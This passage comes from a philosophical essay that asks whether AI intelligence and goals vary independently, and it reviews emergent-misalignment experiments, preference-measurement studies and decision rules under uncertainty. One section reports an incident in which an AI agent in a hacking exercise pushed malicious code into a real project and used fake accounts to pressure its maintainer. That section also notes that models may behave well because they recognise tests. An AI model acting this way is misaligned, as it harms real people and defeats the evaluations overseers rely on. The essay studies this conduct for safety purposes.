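where *V* is a value system and *T* is everything that goes into making the AI. The commenter's example is an agent whose whole environment is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which either player gains by cheating in a single round but both do better over many rounds if they cooperate. The commenter expects such agents to converge on cooperation. That is plausible, but two players who always cheat can also get stuck, because neither gains by being the first to stop. So even in this tiny world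 the rules don't determine the values, and we would have to know how the agents learn.

For current AI systems, *T* includes the developers' aims, the human writing they use as data, the behaviour they reward, the inductive bias of the training method and any competition between systems.

### What rewards can teach

Developers can vary the reward more freely than anything else on this list. They can train systems successfully with almost any reward function, which Dung calls an analogue of the orthogonality thesis, with the reward in place of the final goal and skill at earning it in place of intelligence. One exception is a reward that is given too rarely. A system that earned a point only for proving a famous theorem would almost never find a proof by chance, so it would get too little reward to learn from.

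Training could produce a system devoted to almost any score, but that doesn't make all such systems equally likely. Developers choose the scores, and they mostly choose ones that they hope will make a useful product. Anyone who knows that a company is training a coding assistant can rule out most reward functions before the training starts.

Predicting what goals the finished system will have is harder. Dung uses a thin notion of goals, on which saying that a system has a goal describes a pattern in its behaviour. In that sense, a system that maximises its reward has the reward as its goal. But if a robot paints a barn, the thin notion can't distinguish between its possible motives until they lead to different behaviour. Dung also doubts that his argument extends far beyond reinforcement learning, since some philosophers deny that a system that learns only by imitating examples can have goals.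 Developers of language models use both methods, first training a model to predict text and then rewarding it for good answers.

### The cost of interchangeable goals

Some planning programs do keep goals and skills apart, like the slot and engine that Belrose and Pope described. One part predicts the result of each action, another scores the predictions, and a third searches for the plan with the best score. Like Belrose and Pope, Millidge considers this design wasteful, and he explains why in *Orthogonality is expensive*.

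Suppose a delivery robot works in a town with 1,000 addresses. If it only ever returns to one depot, it can memorise which way to turn at each address, or about 1,000 facts. To travel from any address to any other in the same way, it would have to memorise 1,000 × 999 facts, or nearly a million. It could instead store a map and plan every trip from scratch, but each trip would then take more computing. A robot with one goal needs neither the extra memory nor the extra computing. It can also ignore every street that doesn't lead to the depot, but then it won't have learned the way if an engineer later wants to send it somewhere else.

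Millidge distinguishes being able to design an AI for any goal from being able to switch an AI's goal while it runs. His argument concerns switching, but as several readers pointed out, the orthogonality thesis is about design. For example, a robot that can go anywhere is expensive to build, but a robot built for one destination costs about the same as a robot built for any other. Similarly, even if an AI with interchangeable goals is expensive to build, that gives no reason to think that a particular goal, such as making paperclips, is unlikely.

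The argument does make it likely that a trained system's skills and aims will share the same machinery, so a developer who adjusts one may disturb the other. It is unclear how far this applies to language models. One reader observed that they can already pursue any goal that people would plausibly have, because their training data contain people pursuing all such goals. For example, a user can ask the same model for a sonnet or a tax return. But these are tasks a model will take on, which may differ from the aims it pursues for their own sake.

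### Does competition favour some goals?

Systems that waste resources on pointless goals might lose to systems that don't. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stand for a while, but sooner or later something knocks it over. Similarly, an AI that didn't spend resources on making paperclips would get better at surviving than AIs that did, and would eventually replace them.

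A small burden can be decisive if it lasts. Suppose two kinds of AI copy themselves, and one kind spends a share *c* of its resources on paperclips in each generation. After *n* generations, the number of paperclip makers relative to their rivals has changed by a factor of

(1 − *c*)ⁿ.

If *c* is 1 per cent, the paperclip makers' relative numbers fall to about 37 per cent of their starting level after 100 generations and to about 1/23,000 of it after 1,000. But if *c* is one in a million, they fall by only 0.1 per cent over 1,000 generations. A paperclip maker that cared about the distant future could also reduce *c* to zero by making no paperclips until it had won.

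*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that realistic training, self-modification and competition wouldn't plausibly end in a goal like maximising paperclips. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, that such a machine could do science and gather computing power "for now", and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality. But it argues that the machine would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its picture of the world changed, and would have to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would have to do neither.

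This makes *c* greater than zero, but the essay doesn't estimate its size. Keeping track of what a paperclip is seems easy for a machine that can take over a solar system. It is also not obvious that intelligence always wins. One commenter noted that ants are enormously successful without it, and suggested that a world of programs that need few resources and copy quickly might favour huge numbers of simple ones. The essayist replied that ants aren't competing with people to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt.

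According to the essay, the strongest objection is that a stupid goal needs to win only once, because the first AI to gain overwhelming power could stop all competition and keep whatever goal it had. The essay answers that holding on to such power would take great intelligence. That may be so, but a paperclip maximiser would have every reason to use its intelligence to keep power, and with no rivals left, nothing would select against its goal.

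Defenders of the orthogonality thesis objected instead that the essay attacked a claim they had never made. One thought it obvious that competition makes some goals more likely than others, but replied that the thesis concerns only what someone who deeply understood intelligence could build from scratch. If he is right, the two sides agree about what is possible and disagree only about P(*V* | *T*).

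The essay describes evidence that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models that keep pursuing the literal targets of their training even as their concepts change. Its prediction is not reassuring, because the winners would value intelligence and the author doesn't expect them to care about people.

### Values that come with the text

AI systems currently compete mostly for users. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen considers this the main difference between AI and living things. Natural selection gave animals internal ways of judging what is good or bad for their survival. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill the animal. Because animals also had to compete for food and mates, they evolved drives to dominate their rivals. People keep an AI system only if it is useful to them, so Heylighen expects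 it to be submissive and even to flatter its users. He regards flattery as a real danger because chatbots have encouraged some people's delusions.

Heylighen also argues that a language model inevitably absorbs values along with facts. It learns to predict how a text will continue, and most authors write things that their readers find acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will therefore produce something like "morally wrong" rather than "OK". He puts the probability that a model asked to design a paperclip factory will suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

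His account of text is a good reason to expect human-like values in a language model and counts against the independence reading for such models. But zero is too low an estimate. People also write propaganda, crime novels and stories about machines that turn people into paperclips, and a model that can continue a villain's speech has learned something about villains. The model's data contains many characters, and which of them it will resemble depends on the rest of its training.

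Heylighen argues more generally that a powerful mind with a single goal could not work. A 500-word answer, with 10,000 words to choose from at each step, could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could check them all to find which would lead to the most paperclips. People and language models avoid the problem by considering only what seems relevant, and Heylighen thinks that their values determine what seems relevant. Without those values, he says, the machine would have to check every possible answer.

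His example of chess shows what is wrong with this step. By his estimate, a game has about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves. Programs whose only aim is to win nevertheless play far better than any human, because they have good ways of picking out promising moves. The real world is much less orderly than a chessboard, so a paperclip maximiser would need far better shortcuts. Those shortcuts would have to help it make paperclips, but the argument does not show that they must include concern for people.

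### Bad code and bad character

Heylighen, like Railton in his work on children, expects abilities and values to develop together. Experiments on language models have found combinations of the two that few people expected. Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that their developers had already trained to be safe and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a narrow task, using answers that contained code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then wrote insecure code, but also gave toxic and harmful replies to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese model specialised for code.

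In one control, models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. In another, models didn't change when they received insecure code in an educational setting, where the flaws had an innocent purpose. The second control is more informative because it shows that flawed code was not enough either. The effect seems to depend on what the flaws imply about the assistant who writes them. Someone who slips a security hole into a customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but showing one to students doesn't suggest this.

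Careless code has no logical connection to cruel advice. A model that wrote flawed code on request but was otherwise kind would have fitted the training data perfectly. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a survey of experts, taken before the original results came out, showed the finding was highly unexpected. So experts who could list the possible outcomes as well as anyone were wrong about which one was likely.

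*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the same effect in three families of models and at many sizes, the smallest with only 0.5 billion parameters. These models were trained on narrowly harmful data other than code, and 99 per cent of their answers were coherent, compared with 67 per cent in earlier work. Coherence matters because a model that rambles may seem wicked by accident. A single very small addition to a network was enough to produce the effect.

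Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches a generally misaligned model more easily than one that misbehaves only in the narrow area, and that the general solution is also more stable. This finding, described in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), may explain why the traits go together. It looks like an inductive bias toward simple functions, since "behave badly" is a simpler rule than "behave badly about money and well about everything else".

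Zhang and colleagues tried to get around this bias by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice and varying how the size of the adjustments rose and fell during training. They found no version that learned the bad advice just as well but gave clearly better answers to other questions. In most of their experiments, the more closely a model fitted the harmful data, the worse its other answers became. They tested only one model and one dataset, so other methods might still produce a model that learns the bad advice without getting worse elsewhere.

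They also made two training sets from real answers to chemistry questions on a public website, one with the most upvoted answers and the other with downvoted ones. The downvoted answers had a larger effect, but both sets made the models more misaligned in general. A model is very unlikely to have learned bad values from good chemistry answers, so some of the effect may come from forgetting, in which any new training wears away earlier safety training. But the secure code in the original experiment didn't make models misaligned, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

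The damage also varied between questions. Zhang and colleagues used other language models to score how harmless the answers were, and the scores could range from 73 for one question to 99 for another. They compared these scores with those of the same model before its developers had taught it to follow instructions, when it could only continue text. On the two larger sets of questions, the average correlation was about 0.3, which means the original model's scores accounted for roughly 9 per cent of the variation. A more detailed prediction, based on the network's internal activity as it read each question before the harmful training, accounted for between 20 and 50 per cent. What a model learned early on therefore has some influence on how it later goes wrong, but the fine-tuning data matter as well.

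### What language models prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what models already value, whereas emergent misalignment concerns how their behaviour changes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or one about AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and repeated the questions, since a model may answer differently each time.

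They then gave each outcome a score with some random variation. If outcome *x* has an average score of μ_x and a variance of σ_x², and likewise for *y*, the probability that the model prefers *x* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For instance, if *x* scores one point more than *y* on average and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time. The better such scores predict a model's choices, the more its preferences resemble a single consistent ranking.

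The largest models came close to having a consistent ranking of outcomes. One test is to look for circles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a car, a car to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle among any three outcomes a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. When they answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, they named the option they ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

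These results bear on whether intelligence and values vary independently. Among the models Mazeika and colleagues tested, those that scored higher on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge had preferences more like those of other capable models. Reassuringly, the higher-scoring models were also more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, with a few exceptions. More worryingly, they were less willing to have their preferences changed.

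The independence reading is false for these 23 models, but intelligence may not be the reason. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models' preferences converge because their training texts overlap. The more capable models may also have received more safety training. If capable models had learned from very different texts, their values might have differed too.

Developers can alter these preferences. The researchers trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly whose members were based on US census profiles. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to questions that weren't in the training. The preferences that usually accompany ability in language models therefore depend at least partly on developers' choices.

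There are several reasons to be careful about calling such preferences values. Consistency alone isn't enough, since a program that always chose the option with fewer letters would never have circular preferences, but nobody would say its choices reflected values. The museum question helps because it links the scores to another kind of answer, though that answer is still in words. Asking in both orders removes the advantage of whichever option comes first, but it would also make a model that always answered "A" look indifferent between all outcomes when it had ignored the question.

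The most widely quoted finding is also the most fragile. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They did this by fitting a curve to the scores for different numbers of lives,

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

and working out which numbers had equal scores. If *a* is the same for both countries, the rate of exchange is

exp((*b*_Japan − *b*_US) / *a*).

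Suppose the difference between the two values of *b* is 0.23, a slight preference. If *a* is 1, a Japanese life counts for about 1.26 American lives. If *a* is 0.1, because the model hardly responds to the number of lives, a Japanese life counts for about ten. So an alarming ratio may reflect a strong preference between countries, or a weak one in a model that is bad at taking numbers into account. GPT-4o may also deny having any such preference when asked directly. It is hard to say whether the comparisons or the denial show what it values, and in both cases it is only answering questions.

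### From conduct to values

A model's actions with real tools are better evidence of its values than its stated preferences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) obtained such evidence by accident in July 2026, when it gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network with access to the open internet and some of their safety filters turned off. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

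AISI's *Incident Report* counted 10 runs out of 122, across several models, in which an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of that model's 43 runs. Newer models behaved better when AISI and Anthropic investigated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models realised they were being tested.

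AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* notes that testing for misalignment is harder than testing for ability, because the tester must find out whether a model will misbehave and not just whether it can. Bad behaviour in a test can be strong evidence of misalignment even when good behaviour is hardly evidence against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of models would harm people to finish a task, and that these models pass a certain test 80 per cent of the time, while harmless models pass 99 per cent of the time. A model that fails is then 83 per cent likely to be harmful, but a model that passes is still 17 per cent likely to be. If harmful models become better at recognising tests and pass 98 per cent of the time, a model that passes is almost 20 per cent likely to be harmful, which is nearly the same as before the test.

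Even bad behaviour doesn't reveal a final goal. Mythos 5 used the fake accounts as a means of completing an exercise. It might have cared above all about completing its task or getting a high score, or it might have followed a habit from training without wanting anything in particular. A more innocent explanation is that it mistook the maintainer for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation. The model often did reason that its targets weren't real, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. These results make an honest mistake less likely, but they don't show which of the other explanations is right. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other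 companies.

Suppose a company releases a new model, and someone wants to know how likely it is to attack strangers in the same exercise. If the 122 runs include the 43 by Mythos 5, the July results give three estimates.

| Group that the new model is compared with | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the models in the exercise | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
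| The other models | 79 | 1 | 1% |

All three rates are correct, and the new model resembles each group in some respects, so the data don't show which rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, and the frequency differs between them. The narrowest class is often a sensible choice, but here it contains only the new model, which has no runs yet.

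Knowing what causes a behaviour makes the choice easier. If Mythos 5 attacked because of some feature of its training, the 21 per cent is a reasonable guide only to models that share that feature. Emergent misalignment has appeared in several families of models and after several kinds of harmful data, so it will probably appear in the next language model trained in a similar way. A superintelligence might not belong to that class, because its developers might rely much less on human writing and much more on rewards for long tasks, and it might recognise every test. Mazeika and colleagues found that models became more opposed to seizing power by force as they became more capable, but the most capable model they tested was still far below superintelligence, and the trend could continue, level off or reverse.

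## What can a bare possibility justify?

In March 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan debated on the blog EconLog whether dangerous AI is worth worrying about. Yudkowsky listed the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the possibility that AIs will gain ability very quickly. He concluded that unfriendly AI is a critical problem, and asked which of these claims Caplan denied.

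Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but called this "a flimsy reason to worry", since no creature, group or species is automatically nice. He said Yudkowsky's conclusion needs the premise that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He also complained that, taken literally, rapid gains are possible in every scenario, and he asked for a probability with a date. Yudkowsky agreed that "only probabilities matter". He wouldn't name a year for the arrival of human-level AI, but said that if forced to estimate, he would infer a horizon of 8 to 40 years from his own plans.

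The two men therefore agreed about what kind of premise the argument needs. Caplan found his replacement premise plausible, but only because he expected governments to build un-nice AIs on purpose, and he thought these no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. To defend this view, he has to argue either that dangerous AIs will rarely arise by accident or that they will never become much more capable than people. His doubts about rapid gains support the second claim. The first is hard to reconcile with his acceptance of instrumental convergence because, as one reader pointed out, people could easily make a dangerous AI by mistake if even one with an innocent-looking goal would seize resources.

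Yudkowsky has to argue that the way people are building AI will probably end in disaster. He said he had a causal model in which disaster was the default outcome, and explained it with three comparisons. Superhuman intelligence would put safety methods under the kind of stress that makes rockets explode. Developers might be unable to correct a serious error afterwards, as with a space probe on its way to Neptune. A flawed AI might search for gaps in their precautions, as a codebreaker does. Unlike the orthogonality thesis, these comparisons give reasons to think that mistakes would be hard to avoid or repair, so they bear on the probability of disaster.

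Yudkowsky also imagined astronomers seeing a giant asteroid heading for Earth. Nobody in that situation would take comfort from centuries of rising living standards. But astronomers agree about gravity and can calculate the asteroid's path, while researchers disagree about what training does to an AI's goals. Yudkowsky granted that many people's understanding of the laws governing AI wouldn't, and shouldn't, feel as crisp as their understanding of gravity.

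### Guarantees, lists and estimates

A bare possibility can refute a guarantee, though it gives little basis for estimating how likely something is. It is enough to refute the claim, which Armstrong attacked, that any sufficiently intelligent machine must be good. A developer who guarantees that one particular model can't have harmful goals is making a narrower claim, which the logical possibility of a paperclip maximiser with some other design doesn't refute. A critic would have to show that this model, trained as it was, could have such goals.

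A possibility can also be a good reason to investigate. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) describes a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he would be wise to listen. He has nothing to gain by pulling the trigger, and looking in the chamber takes a few seconds.

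Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, where he thought people knew too little to estimate probabilities. He uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an inference from what an action can lead to, without any probability. Anyone can produce an unlimited number of these arguments. For example, almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war. He therefore proposes two tests. One is to look for an opposite effect that is no less plausible and at least as important. The other is to ask whether the bad effect is just as plausible if we don't take the action.

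The argument "an AI could have harmful goals, so nobody should build it" has trouble passing the test of opposite effects, because the orthogonality thesis also allows for an equally intelligent AI devoted to curing disease. A defender can answer that extinction matters more than a delayed cure, because extinction is permanent, whereas people who postpone building an AI can still build it later. That is a good answer if waiting keeps the option open, but it gives no reason to think harmful goals are more likely.

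Harmful goals are logically possible under any training method, so their possibility is no reason to prefer one method to another. The experiments on emergent misalignment are more useful for comparing methods, because they show that the choice of training data can affect whether a model becomes misaligned.

The orthogonality thesis can put harmful goals on a list of things to investigate, but so many hazards are possible that investigators also need a way to decide which to look at first. Furedi, in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, criticises a wider shift from asking what is probable to asking what is possible, which he thinks has encouraged people to dramatise uncertainty. One of his cases is the millennium bug, which people feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000. This case doesn't clearly support either side. One of Caplan's readers held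 that the bug did little harm because people had spent years fixing it. But the bug was also a known fault in existing programs, so engineers had much more than a possibility to go on.

### Who has to prove what?

Some people reach an estimate by assigning the burden of proof. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, argued in an online comment that the range of possible goals is enormous and only a tiny part of it is acceptable. He asked why we should believe an AI's goals will come from that part without a specific reason to think so.

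This is a fair question to ask anyone who says that AI will be safe. But if they have no answer, that shows only that they haven't supported their claim. A regulator may refuse to approve a new drug until the manufacturer has tested it, without believing that most untested drugs are poisonous. It puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer because approving a poison is worse than delaying a cure. This kind of burden is a rule about what to do while evidence is missing, and the stakes can justify it even if nobody knows the probability.

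Miles can get from "we have no reason to expect good goals" to "we should expect bad ones" only by treating the size of each part of the range as its probability. That brings back the equal weighting that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues against. The word "target" suggests the same weighting, since it evokes a dart thrown at random. Reasoning from size works for Kokotajlo's distant planet, but AI developers are trying to produce acceptable goals, and they train their models on human writing. These may turn out to be poor reasons to expect success, but finding out requires examining them, and the size of the range doesn't help with that.

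An optimist could argue in the same way that most new technologies have done more good than harm, so we should assume AI will too unless we have a specific reason to expect an exception. Each side would then be claiming that its own view should be accepted until somebody disproves it.

### A decision without a good estimate

Suppose a government thinks that the probability of harmful goals in a planned AI system is somewhere between 0.1 and 20 per cent, and can't narrow this down. If the system has such goals, the loss will be £100 billion. A precaution that costs £1 billion would remove the risk completely. If *p* is the probability of harmful goals, the expected benefit of the precaution, in billions of pounds, is

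100*p* − 1.

This is −0.9 if *p* is 0.1 per cent and +19 if *p* is 20 per cent. The precaution breaks even at 1 per cent, which is inside the government's range. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises the same difficulty about whether AI systems can suffer. A precautionary principle needs a probability threshold above which it applies, and under deep uncertainty we may be unable to tell whether the probability exceeds it.

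Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, requires a single probability. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares rules for people who have only a range of probabilities. A cautious one, Γ-maximin, is to calculate each option's expected value at every probability in the range and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains a more permissive one, maximality, under which a person should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range, and may otherwise choose either.

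| Rule | Should the government pay £1 billion? | Highest price at which it may pay |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 0.1% | No | £0.1 billion |
| Expected value at 20% | Yes | £20 billion |
| Γ-maximin | Yes | £20 billion |
| Maximality | It may do either | £20 billion |
| Avoid the worst outcome, whatever its probability | Yes | £100 billion |

To use Γ-maximin, the government still needs an estimate, in this case the upper limit of 20 per cent. If better evidence lowered that limit to 0.5 per cent, the government should not spend the money under the same rule. If it knew only that harmful goals were possible, it would have no grounds for any upper limit below 100 per cent. Under Γ-maximin, it should then pay almost the entire £100 billion, as if disaster were certain.

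The precaution might also be dangerous, because delaying the system could let a more careless developer build one first. If that too is merely possible, and we put no upper limit on its probability, the worst expected loss is £100 billion without the precaution and £101 billion with it. Under Γ-maximin, the government should then do nothing. The rule is a bad guide for people who know only what is possible, because it can justify spending almost any amount on a precaution, and then nothing once somebody thinks of a danger the precaution might create.

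To avoid this, we need a reason to think that one option is more exposed to bad surprises than the other. Grant and Quiggin, quoted in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), argue that if we understand the consequences of one option well, while the other depends on "unknown unknowns", and if most surprises are unpleasant, then an analysis of the known risks will underestimate the harm from the less familiar option. This argument for precaution doesn't require a precise probability, but it does require evidence that surprises are usually unpleasant. It also requires a familiar option, which may not exist if rival companies are racing to build AI.

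In law, a precautionary principle can apply even when experts disagree about whether a threat exists. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts AI's threat to humanity in this category and concludes that it could, in theory, require regulation. That is reasonable if experts on both sides have evidence, as they do about the effects of training. A dispute between experts is more informative than the mere fact that a value system is logically possible.

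The government could also pay for research before it decides. Suppose it gives equal credence to 0.1 and 20 per cent, and a study would reveal which is correct. Without the study, it should buy the precaution for £1 billion. With the study, it would buy the precaution half the time and otherwise accept an expected loss of £0.1 billion, for an average cost of £0.55 billion. The study is therefore worth up to £0.45 billion. If the government had only 10 per cent credence in the higher figure, the study would be worth up to £0.81 billion, because it would probably show that the precaution wasn't worth buying.

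Even a low estimate of a risk can be a good reason to act. Another of Caplan's readers gave even odds to each of Yudkowsky's four claims, multiplied them to get about 6 per cent, and decided that there was probably nothing to worry about. The even odds again seem to rest on indifference, and the multiplication is right only if each figure is the probability of a claim given that the earlier ones are true. But if 6 per cent were correct, the government's precaution would be worth about six times what it costs.

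### Can one refuse to give a number?

The critic who compared counting arguments to a map projection in 2026 preferred not to assign a probability to AI killing everyone. The participant who thought friendly goals were rare replied with a hypothetical bet in which someone unaffected by the outcome wins a billion dollars if AI doesn't kill everyone and pays one cent if it does. The participant said that it would be absurd to refuse and that anyone who accepts has revealed a probability.

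The bet reveals very little, because the possible gain is 10¹¹ times the possible loss, and anyone less than 99.999999999 per cent sure of disaster should take it. The critic answered that he would take bets at extreme odds but was reluctant around even odds, which is how a person with an imprecise credence would behave. Someone whose range is 0.1 to 20 per cent should be glad to pay 5p for a ticket worth £100 if disaster happens, and glad to sell one for £30. At £8 she may decline both to buy and to sell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* treats this as a genuine way of suspending judgement, which a person with a single precise credence can't do because she will find at least one side of any bet acceptable.

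A better objection uses a pair of bets. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a range of 10 to 80 per cent, but the argument works for any range. Suppose someone tells the woman in advance that they will offer her a £100 ticket for £8 and then, whatever she decides, offer to buy such a ticket from her for £10. Buying is a good bet if the probability of disaster is above 8 per cent, and selling is a good bet if it is below 10 per cent. Both figures are inside her range, so she seems free to refuse each offer. But accepting both would earn her £2 whatever happens. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of them, so Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has a precise credence.

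In a 2026 online discussion of *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a commenter replied that a person who knows about both offers should choose among four plans: buy, sell, do both or do neither. Doing both beats doing neither, so she can rule out doing neither without a precise credence. A problem arises if she plans only to sell, turns down the first offer and then reconsiders selling, because selling is now no better a bet than if nobody had made the first offer. The commenter answered that a rational person doesn't abandon a plan without new information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also think that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Elga has since acknowledged, in a correction to his paper, that some rules for imprecise credences do forbid refusing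 both bets.

Even if Elga is right, the orthogonality thesis doesn't become more informative. He says a rational person must have a precise credence but allows that the same evidence may permit different ones. One person could say 0.1 per cent and another 20 per cent, and both would meet his requirement. The government in the example still has to decide whether to buy the precaution. If it pays £1 billion, it is acting as if the probability were at least 1 per cent.

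### Pascal's mugging

If harmful goals could destroy the whole future of humanity rather than cause £100 billion in damage, the break-even probability becomes tiny. Anyone who grants that such goals are possible then seems obliged to fund almost any precaution. Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging", which Yudkowsky coined in 2007, for being swayed in this way by a large enough promise or threat.

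In a dialogue by Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun tells Pascal that he has magic powers and will reward him tomorrow for handing over his wallet. He asks whether it isn't at least possible that he is telling the truth. Pascal admits that it is, and puts the probability that the mugger would keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days, so the expected gain is

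10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days,

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal did no harm by admitting the possibility. His mistake, if he made one, was to give every promise the same probability, however large the promise, because the mugger could then promise as much as he needed. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal is more careful and lowers his estimate of being paid when the mugger raises his offer from 10 times the value of the wallet to 2,000 times. If he had continued this way, giving a promise of *N* days a probability of 1 in 100*N*, the expected reward would have been a hundredth of a day however large *N* was. His credence would have stayed above zero, as regularity requires. It is harder to explain why credence should fall exactly as fast as the promise grows, particularly if someone might have unlimited powers.

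*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, and the argument for buying it relies on the tiny probability that an everyday action will affect the fate of humanity. Hansson's test of opposite effects applies here, because keeping the money might also save humanity. Without evidence that favours either action, these possibilities give no reason to buy the pint.

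A small probability doesn't by itself make a decision Pascalian. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million. Even the bottom of the government's range, 0.1 per cent, is a thousand times that.

A high probability of disaster doesn't rule out a Pascal's mugging either. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to make sure the result is heaven in return for your wallet. The probability of hell is 50 per cent, but you would still be foolish to pay, because he almost certainly can't affect the coin. Your decision should depend on the probability that your action makes the difference. The government's precaution was worth buying at 20 per cent because it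 removed the whole risk. If it only lowered the probability from 20 to 19.999999 per cent, it would cost £1 billion for an expected benefit of £1,000.

Thornley thinks that work on AI safety passes this test, since most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. A commenter replied that such work can also cause a disaster, and that people in the field already believe this about some of each other's projects. Thornley agreed that both probabilities count. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds that the more speculative a project is, the more likely it is to do worse than its supporters' best estimate, because they have more room to make mistakes in its favour.
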